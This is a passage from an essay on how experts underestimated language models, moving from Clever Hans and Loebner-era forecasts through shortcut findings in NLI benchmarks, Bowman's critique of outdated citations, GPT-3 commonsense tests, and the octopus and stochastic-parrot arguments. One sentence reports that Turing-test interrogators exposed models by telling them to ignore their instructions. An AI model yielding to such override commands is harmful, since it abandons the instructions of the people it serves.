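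The low forecasts had other grounds. In the early 1970s, some twenty years before the first contest, the philosopher Richard Purtill called it "immensely improbable" that a computer would play the full game in the foreseeable future. French made the boldest prediction in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), which argues that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. An interrogator would ask questions that draw on a lifetime of bodily experience and unconscious association. For example, French suggests asking the computer to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross swamps, or to say whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels like pins and needles.

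Jones and Bergen's evidence on that prediction is mixed. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions. These experiments did not compare a machine's answers with a long list of surveyed human ones, as French proposed, so the prediction remains open in its strict form. The prediction came from a theory of how people acquire concepts, not from the failures of PC Therapist and its successors.

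No prominent expert appears to have made a low forecast because of the Loebner record, so the contest does not meet the second condition for a blind spot. The nearest case is Marcus's article on LaMDA, which listed Eugene Goostman alongside ELIZA. But Goostman became famous through the University of Reading's event, not the Loebner Prize, and it gave Marcus at most a second example for an opinion he already held.

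## Clever Hans and the tests of language understanding

The Loebner judges who took PC Therapist for a person had read meaning into its replies. Similarly, people who questioned a horse called Hans in Berlin in 1904 unknowingly gave him the answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how, and researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when an animal or a machine gets right answers from cues unrelated to the ability being tested. Between 2017 and 2019, several teams found something similar in tests of language understanding. Their experiments were sound, but other researchers continued to cite such results as facts about newer systems that the experiments had not covered.

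### How Pfungst tested the horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher who taught him the way he had taught children. Hans answered by tapping a hoof and seemed able to read, spell, do sums and name musical notes. Believers and sceptics argued until a scientific commission assigned Pfungst to run experiments, according to Skeptical Inquirer (2013).

In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing each kind of question both in trials where the questioner knew the answer and in trials where he did not. To test reading, for instance, Pfungst showed the horse a number on a card that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both.

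| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a given word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Von Osten did no better than anyone else. Hans tapped 14 times when von Osten held up an 8 without seeing it, but 8 times when von Osten knew the number.

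Pfungst then looked for the cue. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken only inwardly, but Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question at all. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of those in which he could. An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly misled everyone, because in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped. He got 72% of these right, and von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see anyone.

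Pfungst finally found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners made both movements without meaning to.

Pfungst therefore showed more than most debunkers do, though only about one horse. He proved that the public demonstrations were bad evidence, and also that Hans could not count, since a horse that could count would not need a questioner who knew the answer. He explained Hans's successes as well as his failures. The philosopher Vinciane Despret points out in *The Body We Care For* (2004) that Hans was remarkably good at reading human bodies, an ability Pfungst discovered although nobody had been looking for it.

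Some seventy years later, critics used the episode against attempts to teach apes sign language or other symbols. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1980, Jean Umiker-Sebeok and Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in the study of signs, dismissed the idea of language-like performances by apes as a will-o'-the-wisp. Some of their objections were specific and fair, such as that the gorilla Koko could have moved the box used in her blind tests. Sebeok seems to have gone further than his evidence, though. Fowler (1980), in *The Clever Hans Phenomenon Conference*, a hostile account of a meeting Sebeok helped to organise, relates a researcher's complaint that Sebeok refused to watch a videotape of two chimpanzees using symbols to exchange food with no human present. After going back through the files on Hans, Despret (2015) concluded that the accusation of cueing is "often overstated".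 Cueing does not easily explain the later performance of the bonobo Kanzi, who heard many of his instructions from behind a one-way mirror. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* looks at 17 pairs of such instructions in which the same words in a different order called for a different action, and Kanzi carried out both correctly in 11 pairs. Some critics of ape research probably did overuse Clever Hans, but the psychologist Michael Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies still get through peer review without proper controls for cueing.

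### A classifier that saw half the question

The machine version of Clever Hans appeared in a task called natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two widely used collections of such pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

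In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well a program could do without seeing the premise. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so such a program should do no better than always giving the most common answer, which is right about 35% of the time. Their simple classifier, which used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right.

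The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that gave clues to the correct labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction says she is "not" taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the collection, words such as "nobody" and "never" usually meant contradiction, and an added purpose usually meant neutral. Sentence length was also a clue, because workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by cutting words from the premise.

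Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading models on the "hard" items, meaning those the simple classifier had got wrong. The best of the three scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test and 72.7% on the hard items. The drop showed that the overall scores were inflated, which supports the team's conclusion that the field had overestimated its progress. But a model that had learned only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong too, so the 72.7% is also some evidence that the models were doing more than reading the hypothesis for clues.

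One of the team was Samuel Bowman, who had led the creation of SNLI.

### The HANS test set

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models relied on a shortcut they suspected, which was to treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis built from its words. The shortcut usually works on MultiNLI's training examples, where 2,158 fit the rule and 261 break it. It fails on a pair like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

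They also tested two narrower versions of the rule. In one, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". In the other, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them.

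BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got these results:

| Shortcut | BERT's score where the shortcut is right | BERT's score where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from the premise | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. A score of 4% is much more revealing than 50%, because a system can hardly be wrong that often unless it is following some rule. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so this shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

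McCoy and colleagues then tested whether BERT's failure came from its design or its training data. They added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to the training data, increasing it by about 8%, and trained BERT again. The retrained model scored close to 100% on every part of HANS.

BERT could have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some kinds of sentence left out. BERT handled several of the missing kinds well but failed completely on others, including sentences like "The authors were supported by the tourists". On a separate test, which used comparisons and different vocabulary, the extra training raised its score on short tricky sentences from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Although the evidence was mixed, McCoy and colleagues reasonably concluded that BERT's failures came more from its training data than from its design. They had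 shown that BERT used shortcuts after training on MultiNLI. Citing HANS as evidence that BERT could not learn to tell who did what to whom ignores the experiments in the second half of the paper.

### BERT and the word "not"

A third experiment used a test of arguments in which each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose which of two assumptions links them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The argument works if other search engines do not redirect to Google and fails if they all do.

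BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious, because nothing in the training supplied the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the answer required. They found that the word "not" was a clue. In 64% of the items, exactly one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was the right choice 61% of the time. There were other cues like this. When they removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to understand, BERT still got 71% right.

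They then built a version of the test in which these cues were useless. For every item, they added a twin with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption correct. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the argument depends on the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that looks only at the two assumptions will choose the same one both times, so it will get only one of the two items right. BERT averaged 50% on this version, and its best run reached 53%.

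Niven and Kao wrote that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes the networks they trained, but the training set had only 1,210 arguments, with the cues still in place, and training failed altogether in five of the twenty runs. What BERT learned from one small, flawed dataset is a poor guide to what it could have learned from a better one. Niven and Kao also called BERT "a very strong learner", because it had learned when to ignore "not" and rely on subtler patterns.

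In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), the researcher Benjamin Heinzerling compared these results with the horse. He advised his colleagues to assume that a model with a good score has learned nothing useful "until proven otherwise", though he added that nobody was calling models like BERT useless. His rule is sensible for a benchmark full of cues, but it only works if somebody keeps testing. Unlike Hans, language models kept improving, and better ones already existed by the time most people had read about BERT's failures.

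### Old failures cited as current ones

Four years after helping to expose the flaws in his own dataset, Bowman argued that the field had overcorrected. His main example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, published in final form in May 2022, is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers questions about a passage. The added sentences fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. Bowman agrees that the field needed this result and was right to lower its expectations.

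The systems that Jia and Liang tested had learned from SQuAD alone. From 2018, researchers first trained networks on a huge amount of general text, a step called pretraining, and then on the task. BERT was trained this way, as was XLNet in 2019. Bowman compares their scores with that of the best SQuAD system in the 2017 experiment. The harder of the two altered sets tests a system on the worst of several added sentences, while the easier set uses only one.

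| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Easier altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Harder altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the harder set and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. An irrelevant sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points on the harder set, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. Bowman knew of no results for newer models.

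Many later papers cited the 2017 result without mentioning which systems it was about. Bowman's most prominent example is a prize-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, one of the three researchers who created HANS. Linzen cited Jia and Liang to support his claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on unfamiliar kinds of data. Bowman found similar statements in other well-cited papers from the same period.

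Linzen's statement may well have been true. His own work on HANS, published a year earlier, was good evidence that BERT behaved this way. Bowman objects to the evidence Linzen cited, which came from systems the field had already replaced, and to the suggestion that the failure was a basic feature of neural networks. A claim supported by outdated evidence can still be correct, but finding out requires testing the newer system.

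Even careful experiments lagged behind new models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years, and at another conference late that year it was two years. Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that researchers often choose an old model to reproduce known effects. But for some of these papers a newer model would have been easy to add, and the Winograd scores described earlier show how different the conclusion might have been.

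The delay also distorts reviews of the literature. A reviewer in 2021 would have read about the successes of that year's models alongside the failures of models from 2018. Unless the reviewer kept track of which models each result came from, the failures would have made the successes look doubtful. Bowman also criticises how later papers cited a theoretical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, though that criticism is not about outdated results.

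### What a score on an adversarial test set means

An adversarial test set consists of items chosen or altered because an earlier system got them wrong. Typically, people try sentences on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman argues that a score on it is meaningless as a measure of a system's ability.

Suppose a model answers 95% of all questions correctly. If a tester builds a test from only the questions it gets wrong, the model will score zero. A second model that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes will score about 95% on the same test. A model closely related to the first will do badly, however capable it is, because it will tend to make the same mistakes. Bowman pointed out in a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, that one could do this to people as well. Careful readers disagree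 about some sentences, so a tester could collect the cases where one reader differs from the majority and report that this reader doesn't understand English.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a well-known set of this kind, shows the problem. Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write inference problems in three rounds, the first to fool BERT and the other two to fool RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT. When the team trained RoBERTa on the resulting problems, it scored 71% on the first round and only 43% on each of the others. It was plainly using the premise on the ordinary MultiNLI test, where the same training gave it 86% with the premise and between 52% and 55% without. But on the last two adversarial rounds it did about as well when it saw only the hypothesis, so those results alone could suggest that it ignored the premise. The later rounds may have been harder in other ways too,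 but the 43% alone is very weak evidence of what RoBERTa could do.

Other researchers nevertheless treated such figures as measures of ability. Bowman quotes a 2020 paper by Alon Talmor and colleagues that cites *Adversarial NLI* for the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The claim is odd because Niven and Kao had found such models relying on the word "not". In 2021, Bender and colleagues used results from a dataset filtered by weaker models to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Filtering of that kind can lower scores by an arbitrary amount, though not necessarily to zero.

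### Was fear of hype the cause?

Bowman suggested that researchers were overcorrecting for hype. They had repeatedly seen impressive scores collapse, and they did not want to be fooled again.

When Bowman circulated a draft, one reader accepted his criticism of the individual papers but doubted that a wish to resist hype explained why they understated earlier work. The reader argued that academics do this in many fields, including fields with no hype. Several of the papers cited an old failure in order to introduce a method for fixing it, and a researcher trying to calm people down about AI would hardly announce a system that succeeds where earlier ones failed. Another was a broad survey, which had probably just repeated a description that was accurate when first written. On this view, the causes are carelessness and the wish to make one's own method look good by comparison.

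The objection is persuasive, and Bowman largely accepted it. He replied that an earlier draft had discussed some of these motives, and that blaming hype was a little too charitable to some authors. The objection doesn't weaken his evidence about the citations, but it changes what that evidence shows about the effect of debunkings. A writer who cited Jia and Liang to advertise a new method may not have lowered any expectations because of their paper, and could have cited another one for the same purpose. Heinzerling's article shows that the general caution Bowman described was also real, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

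### How old the tested models are now

Several studies from 2026 measure the delay on a much larger scale than Bowman's ten papers. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 publications. The newest model named in a medical paper was about four months old on average at the start of 2023, and about eighteen months old by the middle of 2026. Randomised trials, which carry the most weight in medicine, were among the slowest. Their median delay was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal.

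Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked at 1,845 publications from many fields. Among those published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Of the journal articles that were late in this way, about four in five were already out of date when the journal received them, so faster peer review would not help much. Preprints can also be out of date when they are posted. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a small audit of 40 items, mentions three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 15 and 24 months old.

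These studies count favourable papers as well as critical ones, so they do not show that critics in particular test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found that the gap between the models tested and the best available is growing every year, but their planned test for a difference between positive and negative findings gave no significant result. Still, a model's age weakens a negative finding more than a positive one. If a 2023 model could summarise a medical record, its successors very probably can too, but if it could not, a reader in 2026 learns little about whether they can.

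### Grading the case

The experiments of 2017 to 2019 were sound, and later researchers cited them by name when writing about current systems. Pretraining had changed those systems in an important way, as the SQuAD scores show. The link between debunking and later judgement is therefore documented in many papers, whereas the evidence in the machine translation case was a single anonymous review.

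Showing that the judgements were too low is harder. Linzen's was probably right about the models of 2020, and Bender and colleagues named no task that could test their remark about language understanding. The clearest errors are flat statements, such as the one about negation, and the suggestion that newer systems failed as badly as those of 2017, when the shortfall had already halved. This is a documented blind spot, but a shallow one, because most of the writers made the mistake in passing and did not forecast anything. Ordinary citing habits probably caused much of it. The original debunkers probably contributed very little, since McCoy and colleagues had reported that more training data largely fixed the failure, and Niven and Kao had warned that learners were getting stronger.

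## Early verdicts on GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) could attempt a task without the task-specific training that BERT needed. The user typed a prompt and the model continued it, so anyone with access could look for mistakes in an afternoon. Critics soon published lists of them. Other critics thought such lists were irrelevant, because a system that learns only from text could not understand it, however well it wrote. Both kinds of criticism led people to underestimate later models, but for different reasons.

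### Marcus and Davis's prompts

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports the results of 157 tests. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests that August. Most of the prompts were short, unfinished stories. In one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, your dining table is too wide for the living room doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, you cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.

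They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tested them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt the game handled well without keeping a record. This made the collection an adversarial test set, so a success rate of about half is weak evidence for or against GPT-3's ability.

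Marcus and Davis drew much firmer conclusions in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They wrote that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", and that a hundred times more data than GPT-2 had received had helped "only a bit". They supported this with six failures, but GPT-3 had passed at least two of the six tests on another run. Summers-Stay had run nearly every prompt twice, once with the model always choosing its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. One of the six tests was about getting a table through a doorway that was too narrow. On the other run, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another test, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 went on to produce a sentence about the Cremation Association of North America. On the other run, it wrote that the cigarette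 butt got stuck in the glass, which they also accepted. The article linked to the full list, but somebody who read only the article would have thought these failures more consistent than they were.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus in *My Bet*. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the same questions, word for word, that Marcus had used against GPT-2. With each one he added a similar question of his own, to check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. He also retried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020. The newer version got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer.

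Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retries only the failures can find improvement but never deterioration. This is a good objection, because GPT-3's answers varied from run to run. If each retry had an even chance of success, four or more of the six would come out right about a third of the time with no improvement at all. They therefore reran nearly the whole list, using one setting and leaving out duplicates:

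| Year | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 70 (45%) |
| 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |

The new version's solution was to turn the table sideways to get it through the door. Its answer to the juice question was that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine, which Davis and Marcus called flawed because grape juice does not harm cranberry juice. But it got a sum wrong that the old version had got right. Given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, its answer was five frogs instead of seven.

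Davis and Marcus graded GPT-3 strictly. In one story, a restaurant serves soup without a spoon. GPT-3's answer sensibly included asking the waiter for one, but they marked it as a failure because it added that you could ask for a fork. They acknowledged that GPT-3 was much less likely than GPT-2 to give ridiculous answers or drift off the subject, but their three grades mostly did not reflect this improvement.

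Some critics suspected that OpenAI had patched the known mistakes. The company had hired about 40 contractors to label examples for further training, and *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. Alexander's extra questions and the rerun are some evidence against this. If the contractors had corrected the published failures one by one, the success rate on those prompts should have risen by far more than five percentage points.

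ChatGPT came out less than six months after the 2022 table, and GPT-4 less than a year after it, although a reader of the table could reasonably have expected slow progress. Today's chatbots routinely handle questions about spilled juice and wide tables. These particular prompts are now a poor test of them, however, because Marcus and Davis's list has been online with its corrections since 2020.

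### Lacker's questions

The software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 a few weeks before Marcus and Davis did. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which shows the model a few examples. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and got four out of five weight comparisons right, but it rated a pencil heavier than a toaster. When Lacker asked how many eyes his foot had, it answered two. It also gave two as the number of rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and nine thousand and ninety-nine as the number just before 10,000. It could write a line of code that reverses a list, but when Lacker gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order.

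Lacker called GPT-3 impressive in some areas and "clearly subhuman" in others, and he linked to prompts that other people had used to get better answers from it. Some of these came from Gwern Branwen, a writer who had spent weeks experimenting with the model. Branwen had found that its answers to the questions about the toaster and the eyes also depended on wording and settings. According to one user, ChatGPT later handled Hofstadter's similar nonsense questions without a special prompt.

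### What a failed prompt proves

Branwen argued that a prompt can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. If GPT-3 correctly answers a series of questions that it could hardly get right by luck, it must have the ability in some form. If it fails, the tester has learned only that one wording, with one choice of settings, did not bring the ability out. Branwen compared this to giving a child an intelligence test, because a child can easily fail on purpose or out of boredom but can hardly do brilliantly by accident.

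GPT-3 made this problem acute because OpenAI had trained it to continue text, not to answer questions. In a story, a narrator who can't smell his drink is usually about to be poisoned, so "You are now dead" is a likely next sentence even though grape juice is harmless. Changing the genre could change the answer. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* retried some of Marcus's questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. Changing the settings could also change the answer. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that a model that always gives its most probable continuation may repeat a wrong answer every time, even if a different procedure would nearly always find the right one.

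Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They reported that GPT-3 called the mixture of juices safe if they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and then had it choose between "dangerous" and "safe". But they correctly pointed out that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. A model that gives the right answer to one wording in three may have the relevant knowledge and still be useless as an adviser. The two-answer format also shows a weakness in Branwen's position, since GPT-3 could have picked the right answer by chance.

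Taken strictly, Branwen's rule would also let someone excuse every failure, because there is always another prompt to try. But if skilled people have tried many wordings, given examples and checked the settings, their failure is real evidence that the model lacks the ability. A single attempt by someone who wants the model to fail is very weak evidence.

The number of successes a tester leaves out also matters. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis called a new batch of results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story. Few critics were so open. In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had been unimpressed by the Loebner programs, and Massimo Chiriatti gave GPT-3 one test each on mathematics, meaning and ethics. They concluded that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction". *Imitating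 Imitation* objects that the mathematics test was aimed at a known weakness in calculation. Even without that problem, three tests of one model could not have supported such a broad conclusion.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the boldest prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move with the table if you push it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were as powerful as "your GPT 5000".

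LeCun was wrong within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the remark in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as an example of underestimating deep learning, and noted that GPT-4 handled such questions easily. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but earlier text-only chatbots answered such questions too. The original question soon stopped being a reliable test, because models could learn the answer from a transcript of the interview. But models also answer versions with other objects and surfaces, which they could not have copied from LeCun.

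LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if somebody has written it down. Many texts mention cups sliding off trays, passengers on moving trains and dishes that rattle when someone bumps a table. A model can predict the next word in these texts more accurately if it learns the general pattern. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake in 1960, when he assumed that people would have to enter every fact about boxes and pens by hand.

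Unlike many critics, LeCun took statistical learning seriously. In the same interview he said it was quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics" of a particular kind, and he called learning by filling in blanks the best approach available. He wanted machines to learn that way from video as well. He argued that text contains only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know, but the fact he gave as an example of what was missing turned out to be in text.

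### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists, didn't base their argument on a list of mistakes. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, concerns any system that learns from text alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Form is the part of language that can be observed, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. In symbols, it is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent.
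3. Intents are about something outside language. Somebody who asks for the window to be opened is thinking of a window.
4. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.
5. A language model in training sees only the expressions, so it has one half of each pair.
6. Nobody can learn how two things are related by looking at only one of them. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training.

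"Climbing towards NLU" illustrated its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

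The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it may get away with praising the invention, because A will read sense into the reply. Finally, A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has seen nothing like this in the messages, so Bender and Koller thought that it could not help and that A would notice. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the bear message and the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it did badly on both.

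Whether the six-step argument succeeds depends mostly on its second and third steps. Bowman calls the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning has to connect words with the world, a system trained only on text does not have it. But many philosophers think a word's meaning consists at least partly in how people use it and how it relates to other words, and text contains much evidence about both.

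Even if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, one cannot tell from their conclusion what a model will be unable to write. Bowman gives the example of a translation program that builds a rich model of the world from text and uses it to translate. Its translations could be excellent even though, by that definition, no meaning is involved. The argument also does not cover systems that learn from something besides text, such as pictures, and Bender and Koller accepted that such a system might learn some meaning.

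The octopus story, unlike the six steps, includes a prediction about behaviour, that a system without meaning will be stuck when something new happens. This sounds right partly because the octopus has so little to learn from. Two people on islands without bears would rarely discuss how to fight one, whereas a language model is trained on thousands of books that mention bears, sticks and weapons. The prediction also soon became outdated. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, and reported that the model got every two-digit addition right after seeing some examples. It still failed most sums with four or five digits. A chatbot today will respond to the message about the bear with relevant advice, whether or not it means anything by it.

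Bowman found that other researchers often cited the definition as if it were an experiment. Prasetya Utama and colleagues, for instance, cited Bender and Koller for the claim that researchers had studied language models trained for particular tasks and found them exploiting biased patterns, though Bender and Koller had done no such study. Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz cited them as showing that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and then proposed a new way of training language models that still used only form. If the argument is correct, their technique cannot supply the missing meaning, and any problem it does fix is different from the one Bender and Koller described.

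Bowman lists six papers of this kind and calls their implications misleading. He does not blame Bender and Koller, whose central claim he considers sound. But their octopus story probably made the misreading easier, because readers remember a story about failing to help with a bear better than a definition.

### Stochastic parrots and Chomsky's article

Bender published a second influential paper in March 2021, with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is mostly about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in text from the internet, datasets too big for anyone to document, and readers who trust fluent nonsense. Gebru's departure from Google after a dispute over the paper made it famous before it was published.

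"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from a passage that describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". No performance can refute this if "meaning" has the sense Bender and Koller gave it. But the paper also denies that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world, and researchers can test whether a network contains one. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello from written lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. A board with 64 squares is much simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a system trained only to predict the next item can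 build a model of what the items describe.

The warnings about harm do not depend on whether a model understands language. A model can repeat prejudices either way, and a more capable one may do more damage. Bowman worried that people would stop listening to such warnings if they came with claims that the models were incompetent. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who say it understands nothing, even when they are right about the harm.

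Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made broader claims in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, which The New York Times published on 8 March 2023. They argued that the human mind looks for explanations and needs little data, while programs such as ChatGPT only describe and predict. An intelligent person, in their view, can say that an apple falls and also explain why it would fall under other conditions. They wrote that the programs can learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn human ones, so we can learn nothing about human language from them. Like Chomsky's 1957 argument, this is mainly about what counts as a scientific theory, and building an excellent chatbot would not refute it.

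But they also wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". Their example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take this to mean that John refuses to talk to other people, by analogy with simpler sentences. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which the three authors could have done before publishing, and reported that it gave the right interpretation.

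The claim about impossible languages took longer to test. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models with GPT-2's design on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in others they placed grammatical markers by counting words, which no known human language does. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was slight for some altered versions, and tests of small models on one language cannot show what all such systems learn easily. Still, the result goes against what Chomsky and his co-authors had stated as fact.

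### The wagers

To make a wager, a critic has to say what a system will fail to do and by when. Despite the title of *My Bet*, Alexander and Marcus do not seem to have agreed on one. Alexander expected larger models to fix the mistakes on Marcus's lists, but he declined to bet that GPT-4 would make no mistakes of that kind. A model could fix the listed mistakes and still make similar ones. GPT-4 did fix most of the old mistakes, and critics found new ones.

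Alexander did make a bet that June with a reader called Vitor, about a weakness that Marcus had also stressed, which was that image generators mixed up which object had which property. Other people made or offered bets on language models, and their terms were as follows:

| Wager | Terms | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | $100 that by June 2025 an image model would get at least three of five complicated scenes right, with ten tries at each | Alexander claimed victory too early in September 2022 and withdrew the claim, then won in 2025 when a newer model drew all five |
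| Marcus's offer to Elon Musk, 2022 | $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen and following the plot of a film | Musk never accepted |
| Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, 2023 | That no AI would get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's economics exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got its first A about two months later, and Caplan was on course to lose |
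| Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Marcus's $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000 that AI would not manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Still open |

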